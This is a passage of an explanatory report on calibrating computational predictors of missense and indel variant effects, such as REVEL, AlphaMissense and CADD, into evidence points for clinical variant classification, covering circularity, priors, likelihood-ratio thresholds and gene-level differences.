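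Using more recent labels avoids the predictors' training data, but makes it more likely that predictions influenced the labels. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* describes the community test of 60 predictors, whose organisers chose variants that had no label in the main databases before entries closed. The organisers warn that predictions may have influenced the newest labels and inflated the results, because laboratories can now count some predictions as more than supporting evidence. This is less of a problem for the calibration set of Pejaver and colleagues, whose labels date from 2019, when the guidelines still limited predictions to one supporting item of evidence. In 2025, Bergquist and colleagues used the same set to calibrate newer tools, including AlphaMissense, which no laboratory could have consulted in 2019. An older set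 of known answers may therefore be less influenced by predictions than a new one, though it can't include what laboratories have learned since.

As one remedy, Pejaver and colleagues asked that ClinVar entries include the exact version of the prediction tool, its raw score, and whether the laboratory ran the tool or looked up a precomputed score. Anyone who later builds a set of known answers could then tell which labels depended on a prediction and reclassify those variants without it.

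Another option is to keep only the best-supported labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of the gene ACVRL1, began with 311 labelled variants and repeated its tests on 117 whose labels had either a higher review status or a matching laboratory assay. A model that uses REVEL's scores did no worse on the smaller set, which is somewhat reassuring. But only nine of the 117 variants were on the benign side, and the laboratories may still have used REVEL to label variants with a higher review status. If two laboratories consulted the same program, their agreement is weak support for a label.

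### Tests that avoid clinical labels

Laboratory experiments can avoid both problems. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make thousands of altered versions of one protein, put them into cells and measure how well each version works, often by how fast the cells grow. The results don't depend on anyone's earlier opinion about a variant. Livesey and Marsh (2022) recommended such data in *Interpreting protein variant effects with computational predictors and deep mutational scanning*, partly because developers who test their own predictor usually find it superior to all earlier ones.

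In a 2025 study, Livesey and Marsh compared 97 predictors with experiments on 36 human proteins, covering 207,460 variants. They left out variants listed in ClinVar or gnomAD when calculating how well the predictions correlated with the experimental results. For each protein, they compared every pair of predictors on the variants both had scored and checked which agreed better with the experiment. They ranked each predictor by how often it won. Because each comparison stayed within one protein, predictors gained no advantage from information about which genes tend to cause disease.

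They then ranked 83 of the predictors by how well they separated known pathogenic variants from variants in gnomAD, deliberately keeping the variants that predictors had been trained on. For predictors that use no human clinical or population data, the correlation between the clinical and experimental results was 0.978. For predictors trained on clinical labels, it was 0.839, and most of them did better on the clinical test than their experimental results would suggest. SNPred and MetaRNN ranked first and second on the clinical test but 13th and 18th against the experiments.

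Livesey and Marsh attribute most of this gap to circularity. They doubt that the clinically trained predictors learned something about disease that experiments on proteins miss, because VARITY also learned from clinical labels and showed no such gap. VARITY's developers had taken great care to limit circularity in its training. This is fairly good evidence that the gap comes from how developers handle clinical labels and not from extra information about disease in the labels.

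They also argue that calibrating clinically trained predictors on known variants probably overstates how much confidence a score deserves. This objection applies less to variant-level circularity, which Pejaver and colleagues worked carefully to remove, than to shared genes and contaminated labels, which their filters don't address.

But the experiments can't simply replace ClinVar. An assay measures what a protein does in a cell, which is not always what matters for the disease. In the 2026 study, Livesey and Marsh found that the average correlation was only 0.61 between different assays of the same protein, and 0.43 between assays and predictors. Assays of a specific protein activity separated pathogenic from benign variants about as well as the leading predictors did, but the typical assay of stability, binding, cell growth or transport did worse. Experiments are therefore more useful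 for ranking predictors than for deciding how many points a score should get, because a likelihood ratio for disease still requires variants known to cause disease.

Developers can also train predictors without clinical labels. In *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*, Kayaalp, Çil and colleagues (2025) trained the FuncVEP predictors on 18,556 variants whose labels came from assays and published experiments. They tested them on ClinVar variants and measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen pathogenic variant gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. The best version reached 0.993, higher than all 47 existing predictors in the comparison.

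However, that version uses the scores of clinically trained predictors as input, so clinical labels still influence it indirectly. Kayaalp and colleagues reduced the problem by removing a predictor's score for any variant in that predictor's training data, but this doesn't address shared genes. A version without the clinically trained inputs scored 0.972, and one without any other predictor's scores reached 0.948. The last figure is the cleanest measure of what functional training achieves. The full version's additional 0.045 could reflect real information, inherited circularity or both.

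AlphaMissense, EVE and ESM1b, three of the four tools that Bergquist and colleagues chose for their 2025 calibration, were likewise not explicitly trained on ClinVar variants. The exception, VARITY, comes with precomputed scores, each produced by a version of the model that was not trained on the variant being scored. The group therefore did no further filtering for training data. But AlphaMissense was trained on gnomAD variants, as stand-ins for harmless ones. It placed 12.5% of the gnomAD set in its pathogenic ranges, the smallest share of any tool in the comparison, with REVEL next at 13.3%. Bergquist and colleagues could not tell whether AlphaMissense was better at avoiding false alarms or had learned to score gnomAD variants as harmless.

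### Where the 4.41% prior comes from

A truth set can be used to estimate likelihood ratios, but not the prior probability that a variant is pathogenic. Pathogenic variants make up 48% of the calibration set and 31% of the validation set, although both come from the same database a year apart. These shares depend on which variants laboratories investigate and submit, and on how the sets were filtered, so they are not the probability that a rare missense variant in a disease gene is pathogenic. If 48% were used as the prior, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the probability to 65%, compared with only about 8% from a prior of 4.41%.

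Pejaver and colleagues used an algorithm called DistCurve to estimate the proportion of pathogenic variants in the gnomAD set, where nobody knows which variants are pathogenic. DistCurve needs only a sample of known pathogenic variants and a mixed, unlabelled collection. It removes pathogenic variants from the collection and detects when they run out.

The group first reduced each variant to a single number, using an ensemble of neural networks with the same inputs and training steps as the predictor MutPred2. The DistCurve algorithm then draws a pathogenic variant at random from the ClinVar set, finds the gnomAD variant with the closest number, records the difference between the two numbers and removes the gnomAD variant. It returns the ClinVar variant to the pool and repeats until no gnomAD variants are left.

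At first the distances are small, because the gnomAD set still contains variants that resemble the pathogenic ones. Once these are removed, the nearest remaining match is a benign variant with a quite different number, and the distances grow faster. A graph of distance against the fraction of variants removed bends upwards at that point. The fraction removed by then is the estimate of the prior. For the gnomAD set it was 4.41%, or about 16,000 of the 363,894 variants.

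The estimate depends on ClinVar's pathogenic variants being typical of those hidden in gnomAD. If gnomAD contains many pathogenic variants with mild effects that the neural networks score as benign, DistCurve will miss them and the prior will be too low. The method also relies on networks modelled on MutPred2, one of the tools the group later calibrated. Seven of the paper's authors disclose that they helped develop some of those tools. None of this shows that 4.41% is wrong, but another way of scoring the variants might give a different figure.

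The 4.41% figure also describes variants in the general population, but a patient whose symptoms fit the gene starts from a higher probability. The figure is an average over 3,640 genes, some of which tolerate changes far better than others.

### When scores are missing

The predictor EVE learns only from the sequences of related proteins in many species. It uses no clinical labels, so circularity was not a concern when Bergquist and colleagues calibrated it by the same procedure as the other tools. EVE appeared to reach moderate evidence in both directions, but they declined to recommend any thresholds for it.

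EVE had scores for only some of the genes in the calibration set, so about half of the benign and likely benign variants had no score. The ratio of pathogenic to benign variants also differed markedly in the genes without scores, so the scores were not missing randomly. In *Supplementary Material for Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options*, Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues report that the other tools lacked fewer than 10% of scores on average and showed no such pattern.

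For example, suppose 60% of pathogenic variants and 20 of 100 benign ones would get a high score, so the true likelihood ratio is 3. Then suppose the scores of 50 benign variants are removed. If 15 of the 20 high scores are among them, only 5 of the remaining 50 benign variants have high scores, and the ratio rises to 6, which is moderate evidence on the 2018 scale. If only 5 of the 20 are removed, 15 of the remaining 50 have high scores, and the ratio falls to 2, just below the threshold for supporting evidence. Someone with only the remaining scores couldn't tell which had happened.

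Missing scores matter less when the aim is only to rank predictors. Livesey and Marsh compared each pair on the variants that both had scored. As a further check, they gave each unscored variant the most benign score the predictor produces, and the order at the top barely changed. A calibration can't fill in missing scores this way, because it has to measure how often EVE gives benign variants a high score, and the filled-in scores would assume that EVE gives none of the unscored variants a high score.

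## Converting a score into a level of evidence

Pejaver and colleagues used a truth set to measure how strong the evidence is at each score a predictor gives. They applied the same procedure to 13 predictors, and other groups have since applied it to newer ones. The procedure produces a list of thresholds for each predictor. High scores count as evidence that a variant is pathogenic, low scores as evidence that it is benign, and scores in between are not counted as evidence either way.

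### The likelihood ratio at one score

A likelihood ratio compares how often a finding occurs among pathogenic and benign variants. But a laboratory has an exact score, such as 0.80, and few variants in any truth set have exactly that score. Pejaver and colleagues therefore defined a local likelihood ratio, which compares how densely the two kinds of variant cluster around a score:

local likelihood ratio at a score = density of pathogenic variants there ÷ density of benign variants there

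Suppose 2% of all pathogenic variants and 0.5% of all benign ones score between 0.79 and 0.81. The local ratio at 0.80 is then about 4.

A single ratio for everything above a cut-off would be simpler, but it hides large differences. Take a predictor tested on 1,000 pathogenic and 1,000 benign variants:

| Score | Pathogenic variants | Benign variants | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
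| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 40 | 5 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 400 | 10 | 40 |
| Everything above 0.7 | 700 | 130 | 5.4 |

A laboratory that used the average of 5.4 would overrate a score of 0.75, which provides almost no evidence, and badly underrate a score of 0.95. The ratio of 6.74 that Cubuk and colleagues measured for REVEL scores from 0.8 to 1.0 is this kind of average.

Averages over overlapping score ranges can also contradict each other. Suppose a predictor scores 90% of pathogenic variants and 36% of benign ones above 0.4, a ratio of 2.5. It scores 20% of pathogenic variants and 74% of benign ones below 0.5, a ratio of 0.27. A score of 0.45 then counts as evidence both for and against pathogenicity, although 10% of each group scores between 0.4 and 0.5, so the ratio in that range is 1. Pejaver and colleagues considered this averaging method and rejected it for both reasons.

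They also considered choosing all the thresholds together, so that the variants in each interval would have the required ratio on average. But the thresholds would then have depended on how many grades the guidelines contain, and the draft fourth version adds a grade worth three points. With the local ratio, Bergquist and colleagues could add this grade by splitting the moderate range, without changing any other threshold.

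### From the ratio to a threshold

The procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the labelled variants by score and centre a window on each score that occurs.
2. Widen the window until it holds at least 100 labelled variants, pathogenic and benign together, and at least 3% of the scored variants in the gnomAD set. Near the ends of the scale, reduce these minimums in proportion.
3. Count the pathogenic and benign variants in the window, adjust the counts to a prior of 4.41%, and calculate the probability that a variant with this score is pathogenic.
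4. Repeat the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data to find a cautious 95% bound.
5. For each grade, find the lowest score at which the bound meets the required ratio and goes on meeting it at every higher score. For benign evidence, do the same from the bottom of the scale.

Step 3 makes the adjustment because nearly half of the calibration set is pathogenic. Counting each benign variant about 20 times brings that share down to 4.41%. Suppose a window holds 80 pathogenic and 20 benign variants. Without the adjustment, a variant with this score would seem 80% likely to be pathogenic. With it, the 20 benign variants count as about 404, and the probability is 80 out of 484, or about 17%. The local likelihood ratio is then 4.3, which is enough for supporting evidence but not for moderate.

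Because the prior is fixed, each required ratio corresponds to one probability. Supporting evidence raises the probability that a variant is pathogenic from 4.41% to at least 10%, moderate evidence to at least 21%, strong evidence to at least 61% and very strong evidence to at least 98%. Among variants from the general population that score at the threshold for "strong", about four in ten would still be harmless.

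A window of 100 variants is a small sample, so Step 4 uses bootstrapping to estimate how much the ratio would vary by chance from one sample to another. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with some variants appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the ratio. It repeats this 10,000 times. For pathogenic evidence, the procedure uses the lower bound, which is the value that about 95% of the results exceed. For benign evidence, it uses the upper bound, because a lower ratio is stronger evidence that a variant is benign.

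Suppose a window contains 86 pathogenic and 14 benign variants. The estimated ratio is 6.6, above the 5.79 required for moderate evidence, but the lower bound is only about 4.4, so the score counts as supporting evidence. Under this rule, a laboratory will sometimes understate the evidence but will seldom overstate it because of a lucky sample.

The condition on higher scores in step 5 has a similar purpose. A chance cluster of pathogenic variants around 0.60 might lift the bound above the requirement there, but the bound could fall below it again at 0.65. Without the condition, a variant scoring 0.60 would then get more points than one scoring 0.65.

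### A worked example with REVEL

The table gives the result for REVEL. The last two columns come from tests of the finished thresholds, one on the gnomAD set and the other on the validation set of later ClinVar variants.

| REVEL score | Points | Share of gnomAD variants | Likelihood ratio on later variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 or less | −4 | 1.7% | 0.00 |
| 0.017 to 0.183 | −2 (−3 up to 0.052) | 38.4% | 0.06 |
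| 0.184 to 0.290 | −1 | 16.4% | 0.23 |
| 0.291 to 0.643 | 0 | 30.3% | |
| 0.644 to 0.772 | +1 | 6.0% | 3.74 |
| 0.773 to 0.931 | +2 (+3 from 0.879) | 5.9% | 9.79 |
| 0.932 or more | +4 | 1.4% | 57.41 |

The heart patient's variant, with its score of 0.80, gets two points. Under the 2015 rule it would have got one at most. From a prior of 10%, two points raise the probability that the variant causes the disease to 32.5%, so without other evidence it remains a variant of uncertain significance. A score of 0.95 would give four points and a probability of 67.5%, which would still leave the variant's significance uncertain. Scores of 0.45 and 0.60 both give no points and leave the probability at 10%. Laboratories could previously have classed a score of 0.60 as damaging, tolerated or undecided, depending on which of the older readings they used.

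A "supporting" score is weaker evidence than the name may suggest. A likelihood ratio of 3.74 raises a prior probability of 4.41% to about 15%, so most variants in the general population with a REVEL score in that range are harmless.

REVEL is more useful as evidence that a variant is benign. About 40% of the gnomAD variants score low enough for moderate evidence or better. The 2015 guidelines had no moderate grade for benign evidence, so Pejaver and colleagues suggested that laboratories still using those rules count moderate benign evidence as two supporting items, which are enough for "likely benign". A low enough REVEL score could then classify a variant by itself. This is hard to reconcile with the 2015 instruction never to classify on predictions alone, and with Pejaver and colleagues' own statement that predictors cannot classify a variant without other evidence.

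In 2022, REVEL scores of 0.003 or less reached very strong benign evidence, the only instance of that grade among the 13 predictors. Variants with these scores make up about 0.05% of the gnomAD set, and the 2025 table includes the scores in the −4 range.

### Thirteen predictors on the same scale

The other predictors varied widely in how strong their evidence could be and in how often they provided any.

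| Predictor | Strongest benign evidence | Strongest pathogenic evidence | gnomAD variants with no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDel | Moderate | Strong | 26% |
| MutPred2 | Strong | Strong | 27% |
| REVEL | Very strong | Strong | 30% |
| VEST4 | Moderate | Strong | 33% |
| CADD | Strong | Moderate | 27% |
| PhyloP | Moderate | Moderate | 45% |
| PrimateAI | Moderate | Moderate | 49% |
| SIFT | Moderate | Moderate | 49% |
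| Evolutionary Action | Moderate | Moderate | 49% |
| PolyPhen-2 | Moderate | Moderate | 50% |
| FATHMM | Moderate | Moderate | 92% |
| GERP++ | Moderate | None | 75% |
| MPC | None | Moderate | 94% |

Pejaver and colleagues recommended the four predictors that reached strong evidence of pathogenicity and at least moderate evidence of benignity: BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4. A laboratory should normally choose one of them before it sees any scores and use it for every gene. The other predictors remain valid at their own thresholds.

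The thresholds worked well on the later variants. For the four recommended predictors, the likelihood ratio in the strong range was between 39 and 57, above the required 33.53. Every predictor met the requirement for supporting evidence, and all but PhyloP met it for moderate evidence. PhyloP, which measures how well a position in the genome is conserved across species, had a likelihood ratio of 5.70, below the required 5.79. All the benign ranges met their requirements too.

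The test is somewhat lenient, because it measures the average ratio in each range while the thresholds are meant to guarantee a minimum. A range could pass even if its lowest scores were too weak, because stronger scores raise the average. The later variants also come from ClinVar, so they can share any bias that predictions have introduced into its labels.

The gnomAD set provides a check that does not use those labels. If 4.41% of its variants are pathogenic, a predictor that put 20% of them in the strong range would be wrong about most of that 20%. The four recommended predictors put 1.4% to 1.7% there, which rules out gross overcalling but doesn't prove that they picked the right variants.

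### Scores that count for nothing

The last column of the table covers the indeterminate range, which contains scores that don't meet the requirement for either pathogenic or benign evidence. For ten of the 13 predictors, between 26% and 50% of gnomAD variants fell into this range or had no score, and for the other three, more than half did. The share can be slightly lower in patients. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* reports that 23–25% of rare missense variants in disease genes were indeterminate with the four recommended predictors, while 53–64% had some benign evidence.

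A score can be indeterminate because pathogenic and benign variants are about equally common near it, or because the truth set has too few variants near it to rule out chance. In either case the laboratory adds no points, and the classification depends on the other evidence. A single cut-off doesn't allow this outcome, because it puts every score on one side or the other.

A predictor with a small indeterminate range isn't always a good one. CADD leaves slightly fewer gnomAD variants without evidence than REVEL, and it gives pathogenic evidence to 25% of all gnomAD variants, against 13% for REVEL. But Pejaver and colleagues point out that CADD makes fewer correct pathogenic calls than REVEL for the same number of false alarms. Many of REVEL's best calls are in its strong range, which CADD lacks, so comparing only the moderate ranges would understate the difference.

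### Why the developers' cut-offs failed

Laboratories commonly used the cut-offs that a program's developers recommended. Pejaver and colleagues tested the recommended cut-offs for SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD, which are among the oldest and most widely used predictors. At these cut-offs, none of the three provided even supporting evidence that a variant is pathogenic.

| Predictor | Developers' cut-off for "damaging" | Local likelihood ratio there (95% interval) | gnomAD variants flagged | Calibrated start of supporting evidence |
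|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 0.05 or less | 0.048 (0.025–0.075) | 50.4% | 0.001 or less |
| PolyPhen-2 | 0.902 or more | 1.993 (1.560–2.492) | 29.3% | 0.978 or more |
| CADD | 20 or more | 0.157 (0.107–0.215) | 65.1% | 25.3 or more |

If 4.41% of the gnomAD variants are pathogenic and CADD flags 65.1% of all the variants, at least 93% of its flags are false positives, even if it catches every pathogenic variant.

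CADD's cut-off is the most striking failure, because a score of 20 is evidence that a variant is benign. The ratio of 0.157 means that such a score is about six times as common among benign variants as among pathogenic ones. A laboratory that counted it as one point towards "pathogenic" should have subtracted a point instead.

A CADD score of 20 is supporting benign evidence, worth −1 point. Pejaver and colleagues call it moderate benign evidence in their text, but their table of thresholds correctly places it in the supporting range, from 17.3 to 22.7. Moderate benign evidence requires a ratio of 0.1727 or less. The estimated ratio for this score is 0.157, which is low enough, but the procedure sets thresholds by the upper bound, which is 0.215.

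The SIFT result contains a different inconsistency. A ratio of 0.048 would be moderate evidence that a variant is benign, but the table of thresholds puts a SIFT score of 0.05 in the indeterminate range. Whichever is correct, a score at the cut-off is not evidence that a variant is damaging.

The test is harsh in that it covers only borderline scores. A CADD score of 30 is also above the developers' cut-off, and after calibration it is moderate evidence that a variant is pathogenic. The cut-off's main fault is that it gives the same label to a score of 20, which is evidence that a variant is benign.

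The developers' cut-offs may have suited their own purposes. They designed several of these programs to help researchers find candidate variants for experiments, where missing a variant can be worse than a false alarm. A cut-off can also look much better on a test set than in practice, because pathogenic variants are far rarer in the general population. If 90% of the flagged variants are pathogenic in a test with equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants, only 29% would be pathogenic at a prior probability of 4.41%, and those near the cut-off would be less likely to be pathogenic than that average.

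Pejaver and colleagues tested whether agreement between programs would count as supporting evidence. They calculated the local ratio for every pair of the three programs and for all three together, with each score at the developers' cut-off or slightly past it. No combination reached the supporting level, though higher scores from the same programs might have.

### AlphaMissense and other new predictors

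By 2025 there were more than 400 variant predictors, and developers of the newest ones reported better performance than earlier tools. Bergquist and colleagues tested whether this better performance made the predictions stronger clinical evidence. They calibrated AlphaMissense, ESM1b and VARITY with the data sets and procedure used in 2022. ESM1b is a protein language model, a neural network that learns patterns in protein sequences much as other language models learn patterns in sentences. The version of VARITY they used was trained only on rare variants.

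The table shows the thresholds for these three and for the recommended predictors other than REVEL. On the ESM1b scale, lower scores mean more damage.

| Predictor | −2 or stronger | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMissense | ≤ 0.099 | 0.100 to 0.169 | 0.170 to 0.791 | 0.792 to 0.905 | 0.906 to 0.971 | 0.972 to 0.989 | ≥ 0.990 |
| ESM1b | ≥ −3.1 | −6.3 to −3.2 | −10.6 to −6.4 | −12.1 to −10.7 | −13.9 to −12.2 | −23.9 to −14.0 | ≤ −24.0 |
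| VARITY | ≤ 0.116 | 0.117 to 0.251 | 0.252 to 0.674 | 0.675 to 0.841 | 0.842 to 0.914 | 0.915 to 0.964 | ≥ 0.965 |
| BayesDel | ≤ −0.360 | −0.359 to −0.180 | −0.179 to 0.129 | 0.130 to 0.269 | 0.270 to 0.409 | 0.410 to 0.499 | ≥ 0.500 |
| MutPred2 | ≤ 0.197 | 0.198 to 0.391 | 0.392 to 0.736 | 0.737 to 0.828 | 0.829 to 0.894 | 0.895 to 0.931 | ≥ 0.932 |
| VEST4 | ≤ 0.302 | 0.303 to 0.449 | 0.450 to 0.763 | 0.764 to 0.860 | 0.861 to 0.908 | 0.909 to 0.964 | ≥ 0.965 |

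The same score can be quite different strengths of evidence depending on which predictor produced it. A score of 0.95 counts for four points if it comes from REVEL but only two if it comes from AlphaMissense.

The developers' recommended cut-offs failed again, since both 0.564 for AlphaMissense and −7.5 for ESM1b are in the indeterminate range. AlphaMissense's developers had also described 32% of all possible missense variants as "likely pathogenic". Bergquist and colleagues objected to the phrase because in clinical use it refers to a conclusion drawn from several kinds of evidence.

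All three new predictors reached strong evidence of pathogenicity and at least moderate evidence of benignity, so Bergquist and colleagues recommended them as alternatives to the older four. They found "at best only modest improvements" in the balance between strong evidence and false alarms. On the later ClinVar variants, AlphaMissense and VARITY had higher likelihood ratios in the strong range than the older predictors, but so few variants fell in that range that the difference may be chance. None of the later variants reached the ESM1b threshold for strong evidence, −24.0, so that threshold is untested. Some of the older predictors also had likelihood ratios below the required value in the new three-point range, so +3 is the least secure grade in the table.

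Not all research groups have adopted the calibrated thresholds. *Integrated in silico assessment of the regulatory and structural consequences*, a 2026 study of a gene associated with tuberculosis, used them for both REVEL and AlphaMissense. Another 2026 study, *Machine Learning Triage of LDLR Variants of Uncertain Significance*, used them for REVEL but counted any AlphaMissense score of 0.564 or more as supporting evidence. A variant scoring 0.60 on AlphaMissense would get a point under that rule but none under the calibrated thresholds. The study's benign cut-off was also looser, at below 0.34, about twice the calibrated limit of 0.169.

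### Calibrations published in 2026

The same procedure works for other kinds of variants if enough of them have known answers. In *Calibration of in-frame indel variant effect predictors for clinical variant classification*, Abderrazzaq, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied it to eight tools that predict the effects of in-frame insertions and deletions, which add or remove a few amino acids and leave the rest of the protein's sequence unchanged. The truth set was much smaller than the one for missense variants, with 3,625 variants for calibration and 1,131 later ones for testing.

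The group first estimated the priors with DistCurve. They found that 4.6% of rare deletions in disease genes were pathogenic but only 0.8% of insertions. With such a low prior, insertions need much stronger evidence to reach the same grade:

| Points | Ratio required for deletions | Ratio required for insertions |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2.39 | 3.25 |
| +2 | 5.69 | 10.55 |
| +3 | 13.59 | 34.28 |
| +4 | 32.42 | 111.34 |

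A likelihood ratio of 33 is therefore strong evidence when the variant is a deletion but worth only two points when it is an insertion. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* shows the same dependence on the prior. It recalibrated 60 missense predictors at five priors from 2% to 10%, and the evidence both for and against pathogenicity became weaker as the prior fell.

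No predictor reached strong evidence of pathogenicity for either kind of indel. Five reached three points for deletions, and one did so for insertions. Nearly all the thresholds held on the later variants, though there were few insertions to test them on.

Here too, the recommended cut-offs were far too lenient. FATHMM-indel's recommended cut-off for a damaging variant is 0.5, but supporting evidence begins at 0.961 for deletions and 0.845 for insertions. For PROVEAN, where lower scores mean more damage, the recommended cut-off is −2.5, but the calibrated cut-offs are −9.10 for deletions and −6.69 for insertions. Across the three calibrations, every default cut-off the groups tested was too weak to count as supporting evidence of pathogenicity.

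The indel study also shows that a cautious bound can make a predictor less useful when data are scarce. Abderrazzaq and colleagues had to remove about half of the calibration variants for one predictor, INDELpred, because its developers had trained it on them. With fewer variants left, the bounds were wider and the thresholds stricter. INDELpred provided evidence for only 12.3% of the deletions in gnomAD, compared with 76.9% for PROVEAN. INDELpred might prove more useful if a larger truth set becomes available.

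Two other studies from 2026 departed from the procedure in ways that make their results harder to compare. *The prevalence of protein misfolding as a mechanism for hereditary deafness* recalculated thresholds for REVEL and CADD on a database of deafness variants. Focusing on one disease is sensible, but the study kept variants on which the two predictors had been trained, so its thresholds may make the predictors look stronger than they are. *Evidence-based recommendations for application of construct-based splicing data in clinical variant classification* calibrated SpliceAI, a program that predicts whether a variant disrupts splicing, the step in which a cell cuts and rejoins RNA. The study first chose the cut-offs that best separated disruptive variants from harmless ones in laboratory experiments, then measured a likelihood ratio for each resulting category, so every score in a category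 gets the same average ratio. The ratio also measures evidence that a variant disrupts splicing, and disrupted splicing does not always cause disease.

The local method needs many labelled variants around every score, and few individual genes have that many. In *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026) set REVEL thresholds for individual genes using methods that need fewer variants. In those genes, the share of possible missense variants with some evidence rose from 64% to 76%.

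### Who should do the calibration

Bergquist and colleagues argue that someone other than the developers should calibrate a predictor. They cite community tests in which developers' detailed knowledge of their methods and data had unintentionally influenced their own evaluations. The same could happen during calibration, which requires deciding which variants to include, which training data to remove, how to treat missing scores and which prior to use. A higher prior, for example, lowers the ratio that each grade requires. A developer could make each choice in good faith and still set thresholds that make the predictor look better than it is.

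Kayaalp and colleagues calibrated their own FuncVEP predictors and compared them with AlphaMissense and ESM1b. When they combined the predictions with two other kinds of evidence, the best FuncVEP version agreed with 96% of the clinical labels, against 83% for AlphaMissense and 77% for ESM1b. It left 2% of variants in the middle of the uncertain range, compared with 11% for AlphaMissense. The same group built the predictor, set its thresholds and ran the comparison, so a laboratory would have better reason to rely on these results if another group used its own data to calibrate FuncVEP.

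The 2022 calibration was not fully independent either, since the paper's authors include at least one developer of each of the four recommended predictors. But Pejaver and colleagues applied one fixed rule to all 13 predictors and published their data and code, so anyone who suspects favouritism can repeat the analysis. As a further safeguard, the community test of 60 predictors hid the identities of the teams that entered it until the analysis was finished.

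Software now makes it easier to repeat a calibration. In *Expanding and automating the calibration of computational tools for clinical variant classification*, Pejaver, Sharma and colleagues describe a Python program that calibrates a predictor and converts its scores into points. They offer it to both developers and laboratories. Sharing a program removes differences in the calculation, but whoever runs it still chooses the variants and the prior.

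## When the same score means different things in different genes

The genome-wide thresholds come from known variants pooled across more than a thousand genes, so a REVEL score of 0.80 gets two points in every gene. Those points can be right on average and wrong for individual genes. For example, suppose two genes each have 100 known pathogenic and 100 known benign variants, and consider the variants that score between 0.7 and 0.8:

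| | Gene X | Gene Y | Both genes pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic variants in this range | 8 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| Benign variants in this range | 20 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 24 of 200 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.4 | 13 | 2.5 |
| Points on the 2018 scale | −1 | +3 | +1 |

The pooled data give such a score one point towards "pathogenic". In gene X it is evidence that the variant is harmless, and in gene Y it should get three points. With a 10% prior, the pooled ratio gives a probability of 22% in both genes, while the genes' own ratios give 4% in gene X and 59% in gene Y. A test on new variants from the same two genes would not reveal the error if it pooled the genes again. A language model's fraud scores could mislead a reviewer in the same way if the model rated one kind of honest document higher than another.

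In gene X, the predictor gives almost every variant a high score. Harmless variants score in a range that mostly contains harmful variants in other genes, and the gene's harmful variants score even higher. New thresholds for the gene can fix this because the predictor still ranks its variants correctly. They can't help in a gene where harmful and harmless variants get the same scores, because every score then has a likelihood ratio near 1.

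The prior probability that a variant is pathogenic can differ between genes too. If 2% of rare missense variants are pathogenic in gene X and 20% in gene Y, then with both differences, a variant with the same score has a 0.8% probability of being pathogenic in gene X and a 76% probability in gene Y.

Researchers had noticed differences between genes before the genome-wide calibration. *GAVIN* set CADD thresholds for individual genes. In the genes where CADD worked best, these reached a median accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 84.5% for genome-wide thresholds. *REVEL and BayesDel outperform other in silico meta-predictors for clinical variant classification* (Tian, Pesaran and colleagues, 2019) derived thresholds for 20 genes. Under these thresholds, a REVEL score of 0.60 is evidence that a variant is damaging in MYBPC3, where the damaging range starts at 0.511, but evidence that it is harmless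 in TSC2, where the benign range extends up to 0.703.

The contrast is partly an artefact of how Tian and colleagues set their cut-offs. They placed them at modelled probabilities of 20% and 80%, and those probabilities depend on the mix of known variants in each gene. Their gene-level thresholds performed better than pooled ones for all five predictors, although the difference for MetaSVM was not statistically significant (P = 0.09).

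### Genes that contradict the genome-wide thresholds

Tejura, Fayer and colleagues checked the 2022 thresholds for REVEL and BayesDel in 3,668 disease genes (*Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance*, 2024). The study is also a chapter of Fayer's dissertation, *Using genomic technology to transform how genetics is used* (2025).

For each score range, the group calculated the share of pooled calibration variants whose labels contradicted the evidence. In REVEL's supporting range for pathogenicity, 397 of 1,534 variants (25.9%) were benign. They then looked for genes with a higher share. In BRCA1, 31 of the 82 variants in that range (37.8%) were benign, so they called the range discordant for that gene.

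Ninety percent of the REVEL ranges had too few known variants to judge. Of the 2,441 ranges with enough, 73% were discordant. The figure for BayesDel was 72%. About 24% of the uncertain variants in these genes had REVEL scores in a discordant range.

The 73% probably overstates the problem, because a range can fail this test much more easily than pass it. In REVEL's moderate range for pathogenicity, the expected share of wrong labels is 10.75%. A gene needs at least 15 known variants there to pass, but one benign variant can be enough to fail it. Suppose the threshold were exactly right in 1,000 genes with five known variants each in that range. About 434 genes would have at least one benign variant by chance and would count as discordant. The other 566 would count as untestable, so every gene with a result would have failed. Tejura and colleagues acknowledge that genes with few known variants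 drive the result, but they expect most of the discordant ranges to stay discordant as more variants are labeled.

The share of wrong labels also depends on the ratio of benign to pathogenic variants in a gene's records. In a score range with a likelihood ratio of 10, one in 11 variants is benign if the gene has equal numbers of each. If it has four benign variants for every pathogenic one, four in 14 are benign, even though the score is equally strong evidence in both cases.

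Genes with many known variants provide better evidence. The ACMG recommends that laboratories report pathogenic variants in 78 genes even when they weren't looking for them, and about half of the testable ranges in these genes were discordant. In MSH2, a cancer susceptibility gene, REVEL scores are generally so high that benign variants far outnumber pathogenic ones in the supporting range for pathogenicity. A laboratory that applies the general thresholds to MSH2 therefore adds a point in that range when it should probably subtract one. In ENG, by contrast, scores are so low that some in the benign range indicate disease.

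### What the TP53 panel did instead

Pathogenic variants in TP53 cause Li-Fraumeni syndrome, which greatly raises the risk of many cancers from infancy. *A quantitative, Bayesian-informed approach to gene-specific variant classification* (Fortuno, Frone and colleagues, 2025) describes how ClinGen's TP53 expert panel revised its rules. The panel tested the general BayesDel thresholds on 247 variants it assumed to be pathogenic and 71 it assumed to be benign. It also used results from a laboratory assay in which 608 variants lost function and 1,955 did not. The strength of evidence in each score range did not match the grade the general thresholds assign.

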